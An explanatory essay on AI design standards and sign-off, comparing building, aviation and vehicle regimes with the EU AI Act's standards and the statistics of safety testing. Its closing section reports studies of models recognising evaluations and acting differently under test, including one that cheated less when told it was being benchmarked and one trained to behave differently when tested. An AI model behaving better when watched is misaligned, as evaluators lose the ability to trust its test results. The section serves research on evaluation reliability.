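# Design standards for AI systems and who should sign off on them

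## How other engineering fields write rules and approve designs

A design standard is a written rule, agreed by a recognised body, that a design or design process must meet. Sign-off is a recorded decision that something may be built, released or used, made by a named person or body that is accountable for the decision. Construction in the United States depends on both. Before work starts on an office block, a licensed engineer normally has to seal the structural drawings and a public official has to issue a permit.

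Most AI systems go through no similar approval process, and the company that makes one can usually decide for itself whether to release it. The exceptions tend to be in fields that already had a regulator. For example, health regulators now accept some AI diagnostic tools under their existing safety frameworks, as Naser (2025) notes in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, a review of the law on machine learning in construction.

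People disagree about whether AI engineering should work more like construction, and about who would sign off on designs if it did. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a US society for licensed engineers. Its undated policy guide, *Emerging Technology*, recommends putting licensed engineers in charge of critical parts of the development of new technologies, including AI. Other candidates are company officers and boards, independent examiners, and government. Following one ordinary approval from beginning to end makes them easier to compare.

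### One building, from code to certificate

The rules for a four-storey office building in Virginia begin with committees of volunteer experts at bodies such as the American Society of Civil Engineers and the National Fire Protection Association, who write standards for parts of a building such as structural steel, sprinklers and exit signs. *Understanding Building Codes*, a guide from NIST, the US agency that investigates building failures, explains the procedure. Each committee needs a balance of builders, manufacturers, officials and researchers, so that no group dominates. It must respond to every public comment with a technical explanation or a change, and it generally publishes a new edition every three to six years. Many of the changes follow a collapse, a fire or a near miss that investigators have studied.

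The International Code Council, a nonprofit, then gathers these standards into a model code, a draft that governments can turn into law. It revises the draft every three years. Anyone can propose a change and argue for it at a public hearing, but government officials cast the final vote. Friesen (2022), in *Everyone has a voice in building code changes*, defends giving officials the final vote because they have no financial stake in the result, while a manufacturer wants its product in the code. Friesen, an engineer who has served on the plumbing code panel, also stresses that the code sets a minimum safety standard and does not replace a professional's design.

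The model code has no legal force until a government adopts it. According to the International Code Council, all 50 US states have adopted codes from its family. In Virginia, a state housing board adopts the codes, and the 2021 editions took effect on 18 January 2024, according to *2021 Virginia Codes effective Jan. 18, 2024* from the state's housing department (DHCD). A single clause in the Virginia Administrative Code's *Chapter 1 Administration; Section 101 General* makes chapters 2 to 35 of the 2021 International Building Code enforceable, along with the standards those chapters cite, and the state adds its own amendments. That text was still in force in September 2026, so a building could lawfully go up under rules that were five years old. Work on its successor was under way, and Virginia DHCD's *2024 Code Development Cycle* lists a stakeholder meeting in January 2026.

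The owner now needs a designer, and the law restricts who can design this building. The Code of Virginia's *Architects, Engineers, Surveyors, Landscape Architects and Interior Designers* lets unlicensed people design many houses of up to three storeys, farm buildings and small shops. Those exemptions don't cover a four-storey office or any unique design of a structural floor, wall, roof or foundation.

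Much of a structural engineer's work is showing by calculation that a building will meet the code's limits. The New York City Building Code's *Structural Design* (2022), for example, requires a structure to carry defined combinations of load without exceeding the strength of its materials. The structure must also be stiff enough that a floor beam sags by no more than 1/360 of its span under live load, meaning people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes. A 30-foot beam may therefore sag by at most one inch.

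An engineer can check a beam against this rule before anyone orders the steel. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the sag in the middle is 5wL⁴/384EI, where w is the load per unit of length, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. Suppose the floor must carry 50 pounds per square foot, a usual figure for offices, and the beams are ten feet apart. A common steel beam about 16 inches deep and weighing 26 pounds per foot would sag 1.04 inches and fail. The next size up, at 31 pounds per foot, would sag 0.84 inches and pass. The New York code also requires the drawings to show the loads the engineer assumed, so a reviewer can repeat the calculation.

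When the drawings are final, the engineer seals, signs and dates every sheet. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Use of seal*, the seal indicates that the engineer directly controlled and personally supervised the work (known as responsible charge) and accepts responsibility for it. If several professionals worked on the project, each seals their own part, and the one who put the set together seals the cover sheet. In California, the City of Elk Grove's *Buildings Exempt from Licensed Architect or Registered Engineer Requirements* likewise requires the engineer's signature or seal and licence number before the city issues a permit.

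The drawings then go to the local building department for plan review. The head of the department, called the building official, must examine them or have someone else do so, and must give written reasons if they fall short. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 109 Construction documents*, the official may also accept a report from an approved outside reviewer. The people who check an engineer's drawings need not be engineers, because the Code of Virginia's *Other building laws not affected; duties of public officials* allows unlicensed staff to review plans and inspect buildings for a public body. The building official needs relevant experience, normally at least five years, and must obtain a state certification within a year of appointment. Once the appointment is permanent, the local government can remove the official only for cause and after a hearing, which gives some protection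 to an official who turns down a well-connected builder.

If the application complies with the code, the official must issue the permit, even if the reviewer can imagine a better design. To allow for unforeseen designs, the official may approve a departure from a provision, in writing, if the design still meets the provision's purpose and keeps the public safe. The official may first ask for an engineer's statement that the alternative is equivalent. A permit does not excuse any breach of the code, and the official can revoke it if the application contained false information.

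Inspectors visit the site during construction to check that the builder is following the approved drawings. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 113 Inspections* schedules most of these visits for just before the work is covered. An inspector looks at the footing trenches and their steel reinforcement before the concrete is poured, and at beams, fasteners, wiring and pipes before walls and ceilings hide them. If the building official cannot come within two working days, an approved private inspector can inspect the work and submit a report, which the official must approve or reject in writing. Some structural work also requires "special inspections" by qualified specialists, which the owner pays for.

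After the last inspection, the building official issues a certificate of occupancy, and nobody may move in without one. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Section 116 Certificates of occupancy*, the official can suspend or revoke the certificate after repeated violations or on discovering that it was based on incorrect information.

### Who writes, who designs, who checks, who permits

Four roles recur across these fields. Someone writes the rule, someone produces the design, someone checks the design and the work against the rule, and someone permits the work to go ahead.

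For the Virginia office, expert committees draft the rule and a state board gives it legal force. The engineer produces the design, and plan reviewers and inspectors, some public employees and some private, check the work. The building official gives permission twice, once before construction and once before use. The engineer signs to take responsibility for the design, and the official signs after deciding that the drawings and the finished building comply with the code. The owner hires the engineer, pays for the special inspections and, through permit fees, helps fund the department that can stop the project.

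Other fields divide the roles differently:

- **Aircraft.** In the United States one government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes the safety rules and also approves each new design. It leaves much of the detailed checking to employees of the manufacturer whom it has authorised to act on its behalf.
- **Medical devices.** The manufacturer tests its own device. For riskier devices, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence before sale, while in the European Union private companies designated by governments do the review and issue the certificate.
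- **Company accounts.** In the United States a private board writes the accounting standards, and the company prepares its own accounts. An outside auditor, whom the company hires and pays, checks them and signs an opinion, and no official has to permit publication.

### Licence, certification and accreditation

All of these systems depend on some way of telling who is competent, and three words for it are easy to confuse.

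A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation, and practising without it is unlawful. Virginia requires a licence for engineering work on buildings, and the state board can order an unlicensed practitioner to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500. The usual path to the licence is an engineering degree, a first exam, about four years of work and a second exam. Of the 2,879 people who took the structural version of the second exam for civil engineers for the first time in 2024–25, 61% passed, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026), a statistical review by the council of US licensing boards.

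Certification is a statement by a qualified body that a person, product or process meets a standard. It does not necessarily bar others from doing the same work. Virginia, for example, licenses engineers but only certifies interior designers, under the same chapter of its code. Anyone may design interiors there, but only someone who has met the board's requirements for education, experience and testing may use the title "certified interior designer".

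Accreditation applies one level higher, to the bodies that vouch for others. A university vouches for its graduates by awarding them degrees, and ABET, a US nonprofit, accredits the university's engineering programmes. According to NCEES's *Licensure*, state licensing boards generally require a degree from an ABET-accredited programme. Likewise, a firm that certifies products or audits companies may hold accreditation from a body that has examined whether the firm is fit to do so.

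### Models, developers and deployers

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. The largest models have many billions of them. An automatic process called training sets the parameters, so nobody picks them one by one. During training, the program attempts an example, other software measures how far the result was from the desired one, and the parameters are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over an enormous number of examples. For a model that handles language, an example might be a passage of text, and the task might be to predict the next word. Developers choose the data, the general structure of the program and the measure of error.

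Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, normally on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model on legal contracts to make it better at drafting them, or on sample conversations to make it refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the result is, strictly speaking, a different model.

Some models do a single job, such as finding possible tumours in scans. A general-purpose model can do many, such as translating a letter, writing software and summarising a court ruling. People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which consists of one or more models and the software around them. That software may include standing instructions, filters that block some requests, and connections to other programs that let the system send an email or search a database.

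The developer trains the model or builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. If a hospital uses another company's general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A company that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is both. Two companies can also share the development. A software firm might take the general-purpose model, fine-tune it on medical records and sell the result to the hospital, and the company that trained the original model may not know that a hospital is using it.

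## Kinds of design standard, and those written for AI so far

Some rules for an office building fix a dimension, some set only a limit, and others prescribe a sequence of work. Standards for AI vary in the same way, and the type of standard largely determines what evidence an engineer must produce and who chooses the pass mark.

### Prescriptive, performance and process standards

A prescriptive standard specifies the method, part or dimension a designer must use. The International Building Code, for example, generally requires each step of a public staircase to be no more than seven inches high, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Prescriptive rules for AI are scarce, but the EU's 2024 AI Act contains one. When an organisation uses AI to identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before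 anyone acts on it.

A performance standard sets a measured result and leaves the method open. The 1/360 limit on beam sag works this way, since the engineer can use steel, timber or concrete as long as the floor is stiff enough. An AI example is UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking. In a specified test, a car approaching a stationary one at 40 km/h must stop without touching it. The software that recognises the obstacle is often a trained model, but the test is the same whatever software the car uses.

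A process standard lists steps to follow and records to keep. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 13485, which requires documented procedures for design, testing and complaints but does not specify, for example, how accurately an infusion pump must deliver a drug. The closest AI equivalent is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within a company.

A prescriptive rule is quick to check but shuts out better designs that its writers did not foresee. A performance rule leaves designers free but depends on a test that resembles real use. Committees tend to fall back on process rules when they can't agree on a method and can't measure the result. For example, US regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but testing one machine for that long would take 114,000 years. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software,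 instead sets as many as 71 objectives for how a team develops and checks the software, such as tracing the code back to written requirements. The weakness of process rules is that a team can complete every step and still produce a bad product.

### Managing AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which a company controls its work on AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and event logs, and the company must justify leaving any out. An outside firm can certify the company, but the certificate covers the management system, not any particular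 model.

One of the 38 controls requires a company to define and document how it tests its AI systems, including the criteria it applies. A company that makes a fall detector, which uses AI to notice when an elderly person has fallen and calls for help, would need a written test procedure with a pass mark, results for the version now on sale, and a record of what its engineers did about any failures. An auditor would check that these documents exist and agree with one another, and might ask whether the pass mark fits the company's own risk assessment, but would not normally run the detector. The standard sets no detection rate that the device must reach.

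The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is looser still. It is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It groups 72 outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document its limits outside the conditions in which it was developed. For the fall detector, suitable evidence would be test results and a plain statement that nobody has tried the device on wheelchair users. Under "manage", someone must decide whether development or deployment should go ahead. The framework does not specify who decides or how good the results must be.

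### Cars, aircraft and other autonomous products

Engineers in transport start from older safety standards and extend them. Carmakers already use ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, or protecting people from failures in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list what could go wrong, such as brakes engaging by themselves on a motorway, and grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. At the top grade, the performance requirement is typically that random hardware faults cause the dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours of operation. For software, ISO 26262 mostly recommends specific development and testing methods, so a single standard can contain all three types of rule.

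Trained models create a hazard that this approach largely misses. A camera and its software can work as designed and still classify a cyclist as a shadow. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such hazards. Under it, engineers must look for conditions that trigger wrong behaviour, such as low sun or heavy rain, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds steps for machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which is produced faster and is less settled than a full ISO standard. Engineers derive safety requirements for the model from those for the vehicle, specify what the training and test data must contain, and assemble an argument that the model meets its requirements. A team might have to state and justify how many night-time images of cyclists it needs, but it chooses the number itself.

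Aviation standards are harder to adapt, because DO-178C relies on tracing code to requirements, and no single parameter of a trained model corresponds to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint group to draft a process standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on "learning assurance", under which an applicant shows, for instance, that the training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, rather than tracing parameters to requirements.

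UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, covers products such as self-driving cars that operate without human supervision. It requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its stated use. For the claim that a car avoids pedestrians at night, the evidence might include track trials with dummies in dark clothing, error rates on recorded footage, and a count of near misses once the cars are on the road. The standard lists many topics that the safety case must cover or, in some cases, justify omitting. Someone independent of the design team must assess the safety case. UL 4600 sets no accident rate or minimum number of test miles, so the manufacturer must propose and defend its own measure of "safe enough".

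### The European standards

The AI Act places heavy duties on providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It sets "essential requirements" for these systems in areas such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that includes an October 2025 draft standard, defines an essential requirement as a result to attain or a hazard to deal with, without specifying the technical solution. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves standards to explain what that involves.

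Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards at the European Commission's request, through a joint committee called JTC 21. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. A standard's number begins with "prEN" while it is a draft and "EN" once it is finished.

EN 18286, on quality management, was a draft (prEN 18286) until this summer. The October 2025 draft requires a provider to work out which legal requirements apply to each system, choose a way to meet them, and document the choice. It also covers design, testing, data, suppliers, later changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The draft defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, while the general quality standard, ISO 9001, also counts customers' expectations, according to a note in the draft. A provider can use other harmonised standards or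 its own solution to meet the technical requirements. CEN's example is a maker of fall detectors that develops its own solution from a detailed risk assessment.

prEN 18228 covers that assessment. The May 2026 draft, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to the organisation itself. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

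Suppose the company making the fall detector decides before testing that the device must miss no more than 5% of falls. It then films 400 staged falls, and the device misses 12, or 3%. If the true miss rate were 5%, the device would miss 12 or fewer less than one time in twenty, so the company has fair grounds to say it passes. The company's risk management file would hold the criterion and the reasons for it, the test plan, the results, and a judgement on the harm that missed falls could still cause. A reviewer should also ask whether young actors falling onto mats resemble frail people falling in bathrooms. A rival that chose a 10% limit could also comply if it could defend that figure against the draft's "generally acknowledged state of the art".

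EN 18286 is the only finished standard among those meant to support the high-risk duties. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard to support the Act. National bodies were still collecting comments on the risk management draft this autumn, with a closing date of 11 November in Germany, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Two other drafts that came out for comment in mid-2026 deal more directly with the system. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) covers logging, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity, including technical measures against attacks specific to AI.

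The standards on how well a system must work are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a draft on accuracy and robustness for January 2027. A separate project on accuracy alone began only on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives no date for a draft. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards and related documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. One of the published documents sets out the competence required of professional AI ethicists.

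To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft can skip the final vote if it gets a positive response in the public enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so a standard can take effect with known objections unanswered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the decision as exceptional and temporary. The Commission has also proposed changes that would cut the average time for European standards in all fields from six years to four, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

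The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. This amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the amendment's preamble, the delay was needed because the standards and the appointment of national authorities were late, and starting on time would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

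The delay has a side effect for designs already on sale. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies therefore have some reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant changes to the design.

Even the later dates seem to leave companies little time to design to the standard on accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 took about a year to get from public draft to official recognition. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness standard would be ready around the start of 2028, roughly when the first duties begin.

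### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Virginia makes its building standards binding by citing them in its code. The EU uses a lighter method, called presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the procedure for AI. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and anyone who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, describes the same effect. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

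The standard is still voluntary, but under the presumption, a regulator who challenges a provider that followed it must show that the system breaks the law anyway. Providers that don't follow the standard have to justify each step of their own approach. Most companies would follow it because that is easier, which gives JTC 21 a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice.

A presumption of conformity covers only what the standard itself covers. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Quality management, the subject of EN 18286, comes under Article 17, so it is unclear how much of a presumption that standard can give, although CEN-CENELEC presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17. In any case, a provider that fully follows EN 18286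 gains no presumption that its system is accurate. The European Union notes in the July amendment that codes of practice under the Act, including the one for general-purpose models, give no presumption of conformity.

Because these standards have legal effects, people who care about the law want to know who writes them and what they contain. In a 2024 case about toy safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest can require free access to them. A copy of the German draft on AI risk management costs at least €173.40. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned JTC 21's transparency and its range of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to act on transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development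 of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A contract can make a standard binding without legislation. A hospital can refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and promises to keep it. If the certificate lapses, the supplier has broken the contract. The promise binds only the hospital and the supplier, so a patient whom the system harms may gain nothing from it.

Courts can also give weight to a standard after something has gone wrong. In a negligence claim, a court compares the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, which is the skill and caution it expects of a competent person in the same position. A published standard is good evidence of what competent people do, and a company that ignored it will have to explain why. Following a standard doesn't guarantee a defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges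 in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

Legislators can specify in advance how following a standard affects a company's liability. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Whether a company pays a penalty can therefore depend on whether it followed a voluntary framework that has no pass marks.

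### How much the standards say about the system itself

A common criticism is that most AI standards govern how a company is managed and barely address the AI itself. Judging this criticism requires separating what a standard applies to from who chooses the pass mark.

| Standard | Main type | Applies to | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | The company | The company |
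| NIST framework | Process | The company and its systems | The company |
| EN 18286 | Process | The company | The provider, or other standards it uses |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Process | Each AI system | The provider |
| UL 4600 | Process | One product | The manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process | AI in a vehicle | The manufacturer |
| ISO 26262 | Mixed | Vehicle electronics | Partly the standard |
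| UN Regulation No. 152 | Performance | One function of a car | The regulation |

The criticism is fair for ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. It is wrong about the transport standards and UL 4600, which make engineers examine a particular product in detail, and it understates the value of the European drafts on risk and logging. ISO and IEC have also published methods for measuring AI systems. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, sets out how to assess models that sort things into categories, so that error rates reported by different companies can mean the same thing. But almost none of these documents set a limit on the error rate.

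The European standards apply to every sector, so no single accuracy figure would make sense for both a tool that ranks job applicants and one that finds tumours. UN Regulation No. 152 can set a limit because it covers one task under known conditions. If measured limits for AI arrive, they will probably come one product at a time. The July amendment may help, since it requires the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and an existing product law.

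An auditor can check whether a company has followed a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, welcomed EN 18286 because it turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That is an improvement on a bare legal duty to be accurate. After an accident, an investigator can also start from the records of these processes, and a company that has to write down its acceptable miss rate may find it harder to defend a poor one. But the standard doesn't set that rate, so the person who signs off on the fall detector still has to decide whether missing 3% of falls is good enough.

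General-purpose models are harder to cover than any of these products, because setting a measured limit requires knowing the task. Developers of the most capable models largely write their own limits, in frontier AI frameworks that each company publishes.

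## Whether a trained model can be designed and checked to a standard

An engineer can check a steel beam because the code sets a limit, the drawings show which beam must meet it, and a calculation shows whether it does. Sceptics argue that a trained model cannot be checked this way because it has no complete specification of what it must do, no part that implements a given requirement, and too many possible inputs for testing to show compliance. If they are right, an engineer who signed off on a model would be vouching for compliance that nobody can check.

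### Specification, trace and test

Trained models are usually contrasted with aviation software. Suppose an aircraft must sound an alarm if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Under DO-178C, the team numbers this requirement, breaks it into more detailed ones, and records which lines of code implement each. A reviewer can then find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for. Engineers write tests from the requirements, for example at 499 and 501 feet with the gear up and down. For the most critical software, they must also show that the tests exercised every decision in the code.

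Suppose the software is a trained model that finds cyclists in camera images. The requirement "detect every cyclist within 50 metres" is incomplete because nobody can define a cyclist in terms of pixels, which is why the developer trained a model instead of writing rules. The training images partly fill this gap, but they may not settle whether to count someone pushing a bicycle or a cyclist painted on the side of a van. A general-purpose model is even harder to specify because it has no fixed task.

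The trace from requirements to implementation also fails. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, points out that the nearest thing a model has to source code is its training process and its parameters, and the requirements document specifies neither. It quotes an earlier aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". An engineer who finds that the model misses cyclists at dusk has no faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedy is more training, which may also change the model's behaviour at noon, so the team has to repeat tests the model had already passed.

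*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also treats neural networks, the usual form of trained model, as unrepeatable, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of most chatbots, because developers add some randomness to the choice of words. But an image model with fixed parameters can be repeatable. The more general difficulty is that a correct answer on one input is little evidence that the model will answer the next one correctly.

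Nobody can test a trained model on every possible input. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^1888 possible versions. Ordinary software also has too many inputs to test them all, but its code treats whole ranges of inputs alike. If its behaviour changes at 500 feet, tests at 499 and 501 feet can stand in for many others, just as a beam that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one. Tests of a trained model give no such assurance, since changing a few pixels can sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

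The premises don't hold for every model. The best-known exception is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained small neural networks to replace its very large table of recommended manoeuvres, which serves as a specification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI by statistics, describes how Katz and colleagues then proved that such a network had certain safety properties. A proof of this kind covers every input in a stated range, without sampling. But the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly and the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Exact proofs become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons (the simple units that make up a network), according to *Bounding the Black Box*, and large language models are far bigger than that.

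The objection therefore rules out certifying a large model the way DO-178C certifies an alarm, but it doesn't rule out every kind of check. Regulators approve medicines on trial results, often without fully understanding how the drug works. The evidence for most trained models must also come from a sample, and the question is how large that sample must be.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

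n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Turned round, the formula says that after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A developer who runs 300 clean tests can claim a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and if one of them fails, the developer needs roughly 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

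*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

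By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure of 275 million. But RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on an average for all US roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets and leaves out freeways. Waymo's total therefore doesn't mean it has nearly proved that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. The company accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths. It doesn't report deaths separately but counts them among crashes causing "serious injury or worse". Its figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58.

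Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence accumulates much faster. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, or roughly 180 instead of just over 1,000. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million of its miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, so a better average doesn't mean the cars do better in every city.

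A regulator could therefore set a limit on injury crashes and expect a large fleet to produce the evidence fairly soon. A limit on deaths would take much longer to check, and most of the evidence would come from cars already carrying passengers.

### When the count stops being valid

The formula depends on more than a large n. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, from a mailing list for safety engineers. He notes that RAND's reasoning assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Under that assumption, he defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The trials must also be independent, so a hundred rewordings of one question provide less evidence than a hundred different questions.

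AI systems are often used in conditions that differ from those in which they were tested. Waymo's main cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in a blizzard. Chatbot testers tend to write difficult or hostile prompts, which is a sensible way to find faults, but the share of those prompts that cause trouble doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations will.

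Updates are another problem, because the count of miles should restart with each new version of the model. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its software releases, partly because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions about any one release. Between March and June 2026, its fleet covered about four million miles a week. At that pace, one release would have to run unchanged for well over a year to reach 275 million miles, and the company couldn't fix any faults it found in that time. Pooling is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the last, but the company needs separate evidence for that.

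A model, unlike a beam, can behave differently because it is being tested, and this is the most awkward kind of failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a model to judge which records of its own earlier work came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its success.

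A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

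Results for a newer model suggest the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave two Anthropic models an exercise with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt identified the exercise as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered only one exercise, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the finding holds up, 30,000 clean trials of Fable 5.2 in an obvious test would provide little evidence of how it behaves outside obvious tests.

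Developers don't always report how much a model's behavior changes when it treats a situation as a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, during safety audits and found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits the company for measuring this but complains that it gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell which way to correct the audit's findings.

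Reading a model's responses isn't a reliable way to tell whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) covers six models whose parameters are public. In every one, a simple measure of the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal measure barely predicted which responses would contain one.

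Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the list of past assessments in its *Scheming research*. Heidari and colleagues recount that the model had remarked on being tested so often that Apollo considered the results unreliable. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo argues that evaluators now need to see inside models as well as question them. Such access could help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they already knew which behavior they had trained into the model, and an evaluator of a commercial model wouldn't have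 that knowledge.

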